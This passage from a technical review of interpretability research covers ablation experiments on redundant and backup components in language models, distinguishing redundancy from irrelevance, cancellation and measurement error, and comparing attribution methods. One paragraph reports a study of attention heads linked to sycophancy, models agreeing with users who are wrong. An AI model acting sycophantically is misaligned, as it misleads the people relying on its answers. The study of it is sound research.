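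Parts commonly oppose each other even when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The strength of this correction depends on the previous layer's output. Ablating a layer in these models should therefore weaken the next layer's correction, which would look like repair. GPT-2 does not show the pattern, so opposition may matter more in newer models than the early work on GPT-2 suggests.

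Both kinds of response can occur together. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), experimenters removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one at a time. As they did so, the backup response grew and the suppression from other heads fell almost to nothing. In a second test, they removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the input to selected later heads. The suppression weakened, but the backup heads did not compensate. Losing that direct input is therefore not enough to activate the backup heads, which must depend on something else that changes when the retrieval heads are fully removed.

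### Finding a backup that looks idle

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to the name movers in GPT-2 small with a method for finding backups. Using zero ablation and their own set of prompts, they started from a logit difference of 2.57:

| Heads removed | Sum of their separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
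| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would predict. For random sets of eleven heads, the actual and predicted damage are about the same. However, the eleven heads account for only part of the behaviour. Without them, about half of the logit difference remains, and the model still ranks the right name higher on 71% of the prompts.

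The method starts from a primary set, here the three name movers, which the researcher has to supply. It then tests every other head twice, once with the primary set present and once with it removed:

score = size of the head's effect with the primary set removed − size of its effect with the primary set present

A backup head should have a small effect in the intact model and a large one after the name movers are removed. A head with the same effect in both conditions scores zero, even if that effect is large.

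To measure the size of an effect, Gong and colleagues record how the ablation changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary. They then take the variance of those changes, weighting each token by its probability p in the intact model:

size = Σ p × (change in the token's logit − weighted average change)²

They average this over the prompts. If every logit rises by the same amount, the size is zero, because the model's probabilities do not change. The calculation does not use the right answer, so the method can find backups without anyone specifying what they back up.

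Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's effect on the logits equals the sum of all its interactions with the primary set. With three name movers in the primary set, this sum includes three interactions between pairs of heads, three among groups of three and one among all four. The method measures the total without estimating each interaction, and scoring all 141 candidate heads takes only 283 runs through the set of prompts. Dividing an interaction among the heads involved is a separate problem.

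They also prove that a backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part in the intact model. Their construction has a backup b, an irrelevant part n and a push w towards the right answer:

logits = everything else + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

Here q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after it is removed, and b and n are each 1 when active and 0 when ablated. While q is 1, the bracket is 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating b changes nothing. A tiny change in b also has no effect, so methods that estimate importance from gradients give b an importance of zero. The same is true of n, which does not appear in the formula. Once the primary set is removed, the bracket equals b, so ablating b removes the whole push towards the answer, while ablating n still changes nothing.

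The removal rule implies that ablating one part at a time can miss a redundant part. The proof shows that any score based only on a part's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can miss one too. It does not cover scores based on comparisons between parts or on what a head attends to.

### Does the method find the right heads?

Gong and colleagues tested whether the method would rank the eight known backups above the other 133 candidate heads. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, while the best of the standard methods applied to the intact model scored 0.665 and single ablation scored 0.603. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed scored 0.758, so most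 of the improvement over that ranking comes from subtracting the effect each head had before the removal.

Despite the score of 0.941, only four of the eight backups appear in the top eight places on the list, and about six in the top twenty. Some of the other heads near the top may be real backups that Wang and colleagues left out.

Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, which might also make the comparison seem circular. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, three of which were among the original eight backups. The method scored 0.983 on this list, and single ablation scored 0.444.

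The second list also shows that real backups can be visible in an intact model. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name gives an AUC of 0.96 for the original eight, and ranking them by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers gives 0.93. Both rankings require some prior knowledge of the name movers.

The backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to any large disturbance. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads and choosing the 16 that best matched the name movers in their depth in the network and in how much their loss harmed task performance and changed the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC averaged only about 0.40.

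Normalisation does not explain the result either. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors at their original values, the AUC rose to 0.983, and the backups' effects still grew about 80% as much as when the divisors could change.

### Preemption and overdetermination

Suzy's and Billy's rocks overdetermined the breaking of the bottle because both hit it at once. Suppose instead that Billy throws only if Suzy misses. If Suzy hits, her throw breaks the bottle and keeps Billy from throwing. Philosophers call this preemption. In Rothman's terms, only one sufficient cause is complete, and removing it allows another to become complete.

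The removal rule does not cover preemption, because one of the sufficient causes requires an absence. Billy throws only if Suzy's rock doesn't hit. A researcher who applied the rule anyway would correctly predict all four runs in the two-part table, but would wrongly conclude that Billy also threw a rock in the original run.

In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers lowers performance by 0.28, removing the backups lowers it by 0.30, and removing both lowers it by 1.30. Nobody could tell from these three numbers which group was the backup.

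Recording what the heads write makes it clear. Gong and colleagues measured how much each group adds directly to the logit difference:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

In the intact model, the name movers contribute most to the answer. When they are removed, the backups' contribution roughly triples. But the contribution of the other 133 heads changes by slightly more in total (1.16) than that of the backups (1.11). These 133 include the negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues found oppose the answer less strongly after the removal. So about half of the attention heads' compensation comes from outside the heads they named as backups, and some of that half is probably due to this weaker opposition.

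A recording shows that the backups changed, but not that the change protected the answer. To test that, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups, holding each one's output at its value in the intact run. A frozen head still contributes what it did before, but it cannot respond to the ablation.

Although Gong and colleagues used freezing to measure repair, the same test can separate preemption from overdetermination. For two parts that can each produce a behaviour, the outcomes would be:

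| Intervention | Overdetermination | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the first part | Behaviour | Behaviour |
| Remove the second part | Behaviour | Behaviour |
| Remove both | No behaviour | No behaviour |
| Remove the first and freeze the second | Behaviour | No behaviour |

The two cases differ only in the last row. If both rocks were already in the air, the bottle still breaks when Billy is held to what he originally did. If he was waiting, holding him to that means he never throws, and the bottle stays intact.

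The backups' response protects the answer. Freezing the eight backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, compared with an average of 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random results varied widely. Freezing the eight heads that the method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90.

The backups seem to be partly reserves and partly ordinary contributors, though. Removing the name movers produces a loss of 0.28. Freezing the backups as well raises the loss to about 0.85, and removing them instead of freezing them raises it to 1.30. The last 0.45 or so is roughly what the backups were contributing while the name movers were intact. This division is approximate because freezing and removing are different interventions.

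The backup heads also respond gradually. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers one at a time and found that the backups' outputs grew at each step. The backups also responded when the experimenters weakened the name movers without removing them. Backup heads therefore differ from Billy, who either throws or doesn't, because their output can increase as the name movers' output weakens.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same task, and that the first to do it also writes a signal that keeps later heads from repeating it. Removing the first head would also remove the signal, so a later head would do the task instead. In support of this, they found that the backup name movers begin to copy names when given the residual stream that the original name movers receive. But they also noticed that some heads with basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token,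 do not seem to have backups, so the idea probably applies only to some tasks.

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on the part of a mouse's cortex that prepares its next movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced this area in one hemisphere, its normal pattern of activity soon returned, but when they silenced it in both, the pattern did not return before the animal had to move. The comparison suggested that either side could maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other. As with the name movers, the experimenters needed both a joint intervention and a recording of internal activity.

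### How much of this has been shown in larger models?

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that only the name movers in GPT-2 small have documented backups to test a method against. They tried to extend their findings.

First, they tested four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, including the name movers, on three kinds of prompt each. They checked whether freezing the heads with high scores did the most damage. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, so the score only weakly predicts which heads carry out repair in general.

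Second, they tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. In each model they removed the four strongest induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token, together with ten more heads chosen by their conditional co-ablation score. Removing these ten did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models. But the ten heads chosen by single ablation, which should miss dormant backups, were more damaging to remove in three of the eight, and one gradient method did slightly better than conditional co-ablation on average. The results show that the score finds important heads in larger models, but not that those heads were dormant backups.

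Other studies of larger models report redundancy that may not involve stand-ins. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that take both images and text, in cases where an image conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed some of the answers, and in 85.5% of those cases, removing any one of the heads alone would not have changed the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%. Removing single heads still moved the underlying scores by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. We would expect this pattern if the heads' effects simply add up towards a threshold, even if no head compensates for another.

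*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) covers a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. The experimenters ablated 57 heads linked to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The rate of sycophantic answers rose by 3.5 percentage points, which they could not distinguish from the effect of ablating random heads. The paper attributes this to redundant pathways, but a null result alone cannot show that a backup exists. The confidence interval also runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 17, so the ablation may have had a real effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

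The name movers are therefore the clearest case of preemption in a language model, since researchers have removed, recorded and frozen their backups. The changes in Chinchilla 7B and Pythia-410M suggest that those models also have backups, but that some of the change comes from other parts opposing the output less.

There is even less evidence for overdetermination by parts that are each sufficient. Mueller knew of no case in 2024, and none of these later experiments clearly shows one. The six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that favour vowels after "an" are a possible example of overlapping sufficient sets. However, they are in six different layers, so the later ones could be responding to the loss of the earlier ones. The table of 64 subsets cannot rule this out. One test would be to remove the earlier neurons while freezing the later ones at their original values. If the model still strongly favoured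 words starting with a vowel, the later neurons must already have been sufficient before the earlier ones were removed.

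## What else could explain an ablation that has no effect?

Ablating a part may change nothing because the network is redundant, as researchers often conclude, but there are at least six other possible explanations. The part may be irrelevant, its effects may cancel out, or the replacement value may be too close to the original. The model may never use the part on the prompts tested, the measure may be too coarse to detect the change, or the ablation may target the wrong unit.

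The key test for redundancy is to remove the parts together. If they can replace one another, this does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, as Gong and colleagues found for the name movers and their backups. Many papers infer redundancy from weaker evidence.

### The part does nothing

Unlike a redundant part, an irrelevant one never starts to matter when other parts are removed, so a joint removal with a large excess effect rules out irrelevance. A joint removal with no effect is harder to interpret, because the researcher may not have removed every substitute.

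Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied a model that processes images as a grid of patches in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*. On 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one attention head focused on the text that hospitals stamp in the corner instead of on the lungs. A classifier that relied on this text could fail at a hospital that stamps different text. But when they ablated the head in a diagnostic classifier, only 5% of diagnoses changed, and the images where the head focused on the text were no more affected than the others.

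Muhumuza and Kalenzi recognised that the head's signal could be either weak or redundant, and proposed joint removal to find out which. They ablated the head together with two others that also had unusually focused attention. This changed 9.8% of diagnoses on the images where the first head focused on the text and 11.7% on the rest, a difference well within chance. They concluded that the signal was redundant and that further heads must also carry it. But the result would be the same if the signal were irrelevant, and if a failed joint removal only means that there are more substitutes to find, no experiment could count against redundancy.

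Their other evidence comes from digitally painting over the text, which made the head attend more to the lungs. This shows that the text affects where the head attends, but it doesn't show that the head affects the diagnosis. They could test for a shortcut more directly by painting over the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes. If it doesn't, there may be no shortcut for redundant heads to carry.

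### The part's effects cancel

If a later neuron responds to a head by subtracting everything the head adds (complete anti-erasure), ablating the head leaves the score unchanged. Removing both distinguishes this from redundancy, because the score still doesn't change, whereas it would fall if the neuron were a backup for the head. Removing only the neuron raises the score. Freezing the neuron while removing the head would not distinguish anti-erasure from redundancy, since the score would fall in either case.

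Effects can also cancel across examples. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) reports an ablation of six heads that seemed important for a classifier's true positives. The classifier lost 257 true positives but gained 50 true negatives. Accuracy reflects only the net loss of 207 correct answers, so it understates how many answers changed. If the gain had equalled the loss, accuracy would not have changed.

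The paper suggests that the gain in true negatives reflects redundancy. A simpler explanation is that the heads push every example towards a positive answer. Removing them would then make the classifier miss more positive cases and raise fewer false alarms, without any other head compensating. These two changes can cancel out in overall accuracy, which researchers can check by reporting missed positives and false alarms separately.

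### The replacement value is too similar

The 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B from *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* mattered under zero ablation but hardly at all when the experimenter used their values from other questions. The full set of replacements shows that this held whether or not the other question had the same correct letter ("A" or "B"):

| Intervention | Change in the logit difference |
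|---|---|
| Set the 12 neurons to zero | −27% |
| Use their values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Use their values from a question with the other correct letter | +1% |
| Use their average over other capital questions | 0% |
| Set 12 random neurons to zero | 0% |

A researcher who used only zero ablation would conclude that the neurons matter, and one who used only resampling would conclude that they don't. The activations were nearly constant. Their median size was 2.53, but a neuron's activation typically differed from its average on other questions by only 0.12. Replacing an activation with that average therefore changed it by about 5%, whereas setting it to zero removed it.

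Redundancy is a poor explanation for the null results here. When the experimenter set the neurons to zero, the rest of the network could have compensated, but the logit difference still fell.

The group of neurons had passed several common checks. Random neurons had no effect, the results held up when the questions were reworded, and zeroing the group lowered the logit difference by 24% on ten new questions. None of these checks could show whether the neurons carried information specific to a question. The paper therefore recommends also replacing activations with values from other inputs of the same kind.

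Zero ablation can also understate a part's importance. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared zeroing with swapping on factual prompts in GPT-2 small. For each of the 24 attention and MLP blocks, they measured how far each intervention moved the logit difference:

effect = average squared change in the logit difference ÷ (2 × its variance across prompts)

Replacing the first MLP's activation with one from another prompt had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing it. On the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in an activation from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from first to 95th among the model's predictions. The MLP ranked ninth among the 24 blocks by zero ablation, but first when the effect of swapping was compared with that of zeroing.

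The choice of second prompt matters here too. Swapping the first MLP's activation had an effect of 0.214 when the second prompt had a different subject and a different relation, such as citizenship instead of occupation. The effect fell to 0.081 when only the subject differed, but was still 0.172 when only the relation differed. This suggests that the MLP mainly carries information about the relation.

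### Patching measures a contrast and ablation measures a level

In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026), the difference between the two interventions becomes a matter of arithmetic. The theory starts from an idealised network whose parts simply add to a score, with no part responding to the loss of another. Suppose that a researcher studies the run on "The Louvre is in" and can copy activations from the run on "The Colosseum is in". For each part:

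change from patching = contribution on the Colosseum prompt − contribution on the Louvre prompt

change from ablating = −(contribution on the Louvre prompt)

Patching therefore measures how much the part's contribution differs between two prompts, while ablation measures how large that contribution is on one prompt. Either measurement can be large when the other is small. Khemais ablates parts by editing the network's weights instead of overwriting activations, but proves that both ways of ablating a single part give the same result.

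For a numerical case, suppose that three parts each contribute −0.6 to the logit difference for "Rome" over "Paris" on the Louvre prompt and +1 on the Colosseum prompt. The rest of the network contributes +0.8 on both. The Louvre run starts at 0.8 − 3 × 0.6 = −1, so the model answers "Paris":

| Intervention on the Louvre run | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | Paris |
| Patch any one part | +0.6 | Rome |
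| Ablate any one part | −0.4 | Paris |
| Ablate any two parts | +0.2 | Rome |
| Ablate all three parts | +0.8 | Rome |

Patching any one part changes the answer, but ablating any one part does not, even though the network has no self-repair. Patching a part moves the score by 1.6, because it removes support for "Paris" and adds support for "Rome". Ablation only removes the support for "Paris", which moves the score by 0.6, too little to change the answer. Any two of the three parts are enough to keep the answer, as in the earlier threshold example.

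Khemais also looked for this gap in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list. Patching the output of its first MLP flipped the answer on 85% of 20 test pairs. After Khemais edited the weights behind that output, the network still answered 57% of the inputs correctly. This supports the point that patching and ablation can give conflicting results for the same part. The search found only one part that could flip the answer, so this is not an example of several parts that can each do so.

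The neurons in Qwen3-0.6B have the opposite profile. They have a high level and almost no contrast, so zeroing them has a large effect and swapping them has almost none.

### The prompts do not use the part

Suppose a part contributes nothing to the score on the Louvre prompt and +2 on the Colosseum prompt. Zeroing it in the Louvre run changes neither the answer nor the score, even though no other part substitutes for it. Patching in its value from the Colosseum run moves the score from −1 to +1 and changes the answer.

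Researchers can check whether the part was inactive by recording its activation before ablating it. If the activation is close to zero on every prompt, they need prompts on which it is higher. Muhumuza and Kalenzi similarly separated the X-rays where the head attended to the text from those where it did not.

A dormant backup can also have a low activation on every prompt. It should become active when a researcher removes the parts it might replace, whereas an unused part should become active only when the prompt changes.

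### The measure misses the change

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, removing single heads often moved a score without changing the answer. Recording a continuous score for each prompt helps reveal such changes, but the researcher also has to measure in the right place.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tests how well language models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, using representations from different layers. In a model with 410 million parameters, ablating a set of relevant heads slightly lowered average performance across the layers but had no clear effect at the best-performing layer. Measuring only at that layer would have given a null result.

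An ablation can also have no effect because the measure is taken too early in the network. If a researcher reads a score from layer 10, ablating a head in layer 12 cannot affect it, however important the head is for the final output. Hu and colleagues argue that choices about measurement are therefore part of the evidence for any claim about a mechanism. One safeguard is a positive control, an ablation at a similar depth that the researcher already knows should change the measure.

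### The ablation targets the wrong unit

Many neurons, heads or layers may share a computation, as in the earlier example of a hundred parts that each contribute 1% of a behaviour. Ablating one of them may then have an effect too small to detect, while ablating a larger unit that contains them all removes their entire contribution.

Removing all hundred parts together would also end the behaviour, so a joint effect is evidence of redundancy only if it is larger than the sum of the separate effects on the underlying score.

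*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examines a model that can take a shortcut by relying on a name. The experimenters blocked the attention connections through which the model read the name, one layer at a time. Blocking layer 16 had the largest effect, reducing the shortcut rate by 41.2 percentage points, but blocking a window of four layers reduced it more.

The paper describes the name as being read "redundantly" across the window, with each layer carrying part of it, but these are different claims. If each layer carries a different part, no layer needs to be able to replace another. Comparing the effect of the whole window with the sum of the four separate effects would help to distinguish the two.

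The experimenters also ablated individual heads, and no head changed the shortcut rate by more than 8.8 points. The ten strongest heads accounted for only 29% of the total positive effect across all heads. Other heads had the opposite effect, so ablating a whole layer could remove effects that partly cancel each other out. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against larger and smaller units.

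### What joint removal needs to show

Removing many parts at once can damage a network in ways unrelated to the behaviour under study. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes joint ablations of groups of heads involved in continuing repeated text. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Removing it eliminated more than all of the measured benefit of repetition, but also severely damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text. Removing random heads eliminated 20% to 24% of the benefit. When the group is this large, losing the behaviour is weak evidence about redundancy.

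The same study also divided each group into five induction heads and the rest. In four models, the effects of removing these two sets separately added up to well over the effect of removing the whole group. If the sets were redundant, the sum would be smaller than the joint effect. A larger sum means that each set does something the other cannot fully replace, as with two parts that form an AND.

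Researchers who remove several parts of a model together should choose a small set that they have reason to suspect. They should compare the effect of removing that set with the sum of the effects of removing each part alone, and with the effects of removing several random sets of similar size and depth. They should also check that the model can still do other tasks.

### A test case from single-cell biology

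In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Some biologists hope to use the model's attention patterns to learn which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory relationships, then ablated the highest-ranked heads.

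The outcome, again measured by AUC, was how well attention scores predicted which genes would change when experimenters turned down another gene:

| Parts ablated | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 or top 10 heads | 0.704 |
| Top 50 heads | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| 50 random heads | 0.704 |
| Bottom 5 heads | 0.706 |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.704 |
| MLPs in layers 13 to 15 | 0.704 |
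| MLP in layer 8 | 0.699 |

Kendiukhov describes this result as "distributed redundancy", but none of the experiments distinguishes redundancy from irrelevance. If the components were redundant, removing some combination of them should cause a large drop in performance, and none of the combinations tested did. Even removing the top 50 heads lowered the AUC by only 0.003, which was not statistically significant.

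Removing 20 randomly chosen heads had a small but significant effect, while removing 50 had almost none. The particular heads in each draw may matter more than the number, so a single draw of each size is a weak control. The small improvement after removing the bottom five heads suggests that some heads lower the score, so the effects of heads removed together could also cancel out.

Kendiukhov checked the interventions and found that they clearly changed the model's internal states, which counts against the idea that the replacement values were too similar to the originals. Kendiukhov takes this change as confirming redundancy, but an ablation can change a network's internal state without affecting anything the measure depends on.

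Many of the ablated parts may act after the point in the model where the AUC is measured. The baseline of 0.704 matches the AUC that Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13. If the ablation experiments used attention from that layer, removing the heads in layer 14 or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 could not have changed the result, since all of them act later. Those ablations changed the AUC by exactly zero, while removing the MLP in layer 8, which acts earlier, lowered it.

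This would also help explain why the top-ranked heads seemed less important than random ones. Attention in the later layers matched the regulatory database best, so many of the top-ranked heads may come after layer 13. When Kendiukhov disrupted the attention patterns of top-ranked heads, the model's output changed 23 times as much as when random heads were disrupted, yet the AUC hardly moved. Disrupting heads that act after the point of measurement would produce this pattern.

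The first step would be to repeat the ablations and measure their effect on the model's final output. If removing the top-ranked heads still had no effect, Kendiukhov could keep adding heads to the removed set. The damage at each size could then be compared with the sum of the heads' separate effects and with the damage from removing many random sets of heads from the same layers.

### Which experiment decides?

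More than one explanation can be true of the same part, so a researcher may need several of these tests:

| Explanation | Prediction | Deciding experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Removing the part with its substitutes does more damage than the separate effects add up to | Remove them jointly, and compare with the sum and with matched random sets |
| Irrelevance | The part has no effect, whatever else is missing | Remove it jointly with each plausible set of substitutes |
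| Cancellation | The part has effects in opposite directions | Measure each type of answer separately, and remove the suspected opponent alone |
| Similar replacement value | A more different value has an effect | Measure how far the activation moved, and compare zero with values from varied prompts |
| Unused part | The part has an effect on other prompts | Record its activation, and repeat the ablation on prompts where it is high |
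| Insensitive measure | The ablation changes a finer or later measure | Use a continuous score from after the part, with a positive control |
| Wrong unit | Many small effects add up to the effect of a larger unit | Ablate the larger unit, and compare with the sum of the separate effects |

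## How should credit be shared among redundant parts?

Once a joint removal has shown that several parts can produce the same answer, a researcher may want to know how much each part contributed. Attribution methods score each part's contribution. When sufficient causes overlap, reasonable methods can give the same part no credit, some credit or all of it, because they measure different things.

### Shares that add up to 500%

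In epidemiology, an exposure's attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred without it. In Rothman and Greenland's invented figures for head and neck cancer, the rate is 12 among people who smoke and drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 3 among those who only drink. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would have been 3, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. By the same reasoning, 67% are attributable to drinking. The shares add up to 142% because many cases needed both exposures and are counted twice.

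This sum has no upper limit. Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014), in *The causal pie model*, return to Rothman's example of the light and count five things it needs, including the switch. Removing any one puts the light out, so each is 100% causative and the total is 500%. Wensink and colleagues conclude that there is no such thing as a "most causative cause". Shares of variation, by contrast, cannot exceed 100%, but they depend on which causes happen to vary.

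Redundancy has the opposite effect on the total. Gatto and Campbell distinguish two fractions. The etiologic fraction is the share of patients whose disease came from a sufficient cause that included the exposure. The excess fraction counts only those who would have stayed well until the end of the study without the exposure, so it leaves out anyone who later completed another sufficient cause that didn't include it.

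Ablating one part at a time measures a network's equivalent of the excess fraction. In the running example, the model answers "Rome" if (A and B) or (A and C) or (D and E). With all five parts active, the excess fraction is zero for every part. If we instead count whether a part belongs to a completed sufficient cause, every part gets 100%, and the total is again 500%.

### Dividing the credit for "Rome"

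Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine switching on the five parts one at a time, in random order. At some point the answer becomes "Rome", and the part that has just been switched on gets the credit. A part's Shapley value is the share of the 120 possible orders in which this happens. A gets the credit in 44 orders, B and C in 14 each, and D and E in 24 each. In symbols, for n parts:

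Shapley value of i = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of parts that leaves out i. Here s is the number of parts in S, and v is 1 if a set produces the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure, the degree of responsibility, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). In ablation, a part's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other parts a researcher must remove before removing that part ends the behaviour. Removing A ends the behaviour once D is gone, so A has a responsibility of 1/2. Removing B ends it only after two other parts, such as C and D, are gone, so B has a responsibility of 1/3. Equivalently, a part's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest cut set that contains it.

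| Part | Effect of removing it alone | Membership of a completed sufficient cause | Shapley value | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 11/30 | 1/2 |
| B and C, each | 0 | 1 | 7/60 | 1/3 |
| D and E, each | 0 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Total | 0 | 5 | 1 | 13/6 |

Single removal shows whether the network can do without a part. Membership shows whether the part helped to complete any sufficient cause. Responsibility indicates how many other failures would make the part indispensable. Shapley values give shares that add up to the whole, and they distinguish A from D, which responsibility does not.

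But a Shapley value averages over many states of the network, most of which may never occur in normal use. The average also hides which parts work together. Nobody could tell from 11/30 that A works with B or C but not with D. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) make a similar complaint about explanations that score a model's inputs. They show that a Shapley value measures how much an input adds, on average, to the sufficiency of a random set of inputs. They prefer to list the minimal sets that are sufficient with high probability. For "Rome", these would be the three sufficient causes.

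### Gradients at a saturated point

Running a separate ablation for every part is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in each part. This fails when the output has saturated. Suppose that two parts feed an output that cannot exceed 1:

output = min(1, A + B), with A = B = 1

The sum is 2, so a slightly smaller A leaves the output at 1. The gradient is zero for both parts, as it would be for parts that did nothing.

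Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual values. Here both parts rise together from 0 to 1, sharing a value t. Each part has a gradient of 1 while t is below 1/2, because the sum is still below 1, and a gradient of 0 once t is above 1/2. The average is 1/2 for each part, so the two scores add up to the full output.

The same method works on the running example if we write it as a polynomial:

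output = 1 − [1 − A(B + C − BC)] × (1 − DE)

When all five parts equal 1, every gradient is zero. With every part at t, the gradient for A is (2t − t²)(1 − t²), and its average from t = 0 to t = 1 is 11/30, which is A's Shapley value. The average gradients for the other four parts also equal their Shapley values. This exact match depends on the polynomial form, which real networks don't have. The path from t = 0 to t = 1 also includes partial activations that a network may never produce.

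### Regression on random ablations

Another way to give redundant parts some credit is to remove many parts at once. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) ablated random subsets of an image classifier's parts and recorded how the score for the right class changed. They then used linear regression to assign each part a number, so that the sum of the numbers for the parts still present predicts the score.

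They tested the predictions on new random subsets. The last two columns give the average correlation between predicted and actual scores:

| Classifier | Number of parts | Share removed | Scores from single removals | Scores from regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.76 |

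When Shah and colleagues removed 10% of ResNet-50's parts instead of 5%, the correlation between predicted and actual effects fell to 0.10 for single removals and 0.48 for regression. Single removals become a poor guide as more of the other parts are removed, as we would expect if parts interact. Two methods based on integrated gradients had correlations of at most 0.11. The comparison favours regression, though, because regression was fitted to 50,000 to 200,000 random ablations of the same kind as those in the test.

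Regression scores depend on how many parts the researcher removes. Suppose that we remove each part of the running example independently, with the same probability. With enough data, the regression gives each part its average effect over the random states of the others:

| Chance of removing each part | A | B and C, each | D and E, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
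| 75% | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Averaged over all rates from 0 to 100% | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

At low rates, another sufficient cause is usually still complete, so most parts get little credit. The Shapley values in the last row average each part's credit over all possible rates.

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the same difficulty in models that take images and text. Removing one head at a time made no significant difference on most examples. The researchers therefore removed 75% of the heads at random and scored each head from the results. They also tested removal rates between 12.5% and 87.5%. Rates above 50% gave better rankings, meaning that fewer of the top heads were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour.

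### Why noising and denoising disagree

Noising and denoising can rank parts very differently, even when they are applied to the same parts with the same pair of prompts. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) explain this difference using a term from epidemiology.

Later layers receive the part's output together with everything that bypasses the part, through the residual stream or through other heads in the same layer. The part and its bypass can each carry clean or corrupted values, which gives four possible outputs:

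| | Bypass clean | Bypass corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Part clean | Y₁₁ | Y₁₀ |
| Part corrupted | Y₀₁ | Y₀₀ |

Noising starts from the clean run and corrupts the part, while denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores it:

noising effect = Y₁₁ − Y₀₁

denoising effect = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀

Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction between the part and its bypass:

single-part interaction = Y₁₁ − Y₀₁ − Y₁₀ + Y₀₀

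Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, so noising measures a pure effect plus an interaction. Epidemiologists calculate the same interaction contrast from the risks in four groups of people. For smoking and drinking it is 12 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 6 cases per 100,000.

If a part and its bypass can each produce the answer alone, the denoising effect is 1 and the noising effect is 0, so the single-part interaction is −1. If producing the answer requires both, the denoising effect is 0 and the noising effect is 1, so the interaction is +1.

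The heads that carry out indirect object identification in GPT-2 small include clear examples of both patterns. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured them on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The figures are average changes in the logit difference:

| Head | Role | Pure effect (denoising) | Interaction | Measured by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
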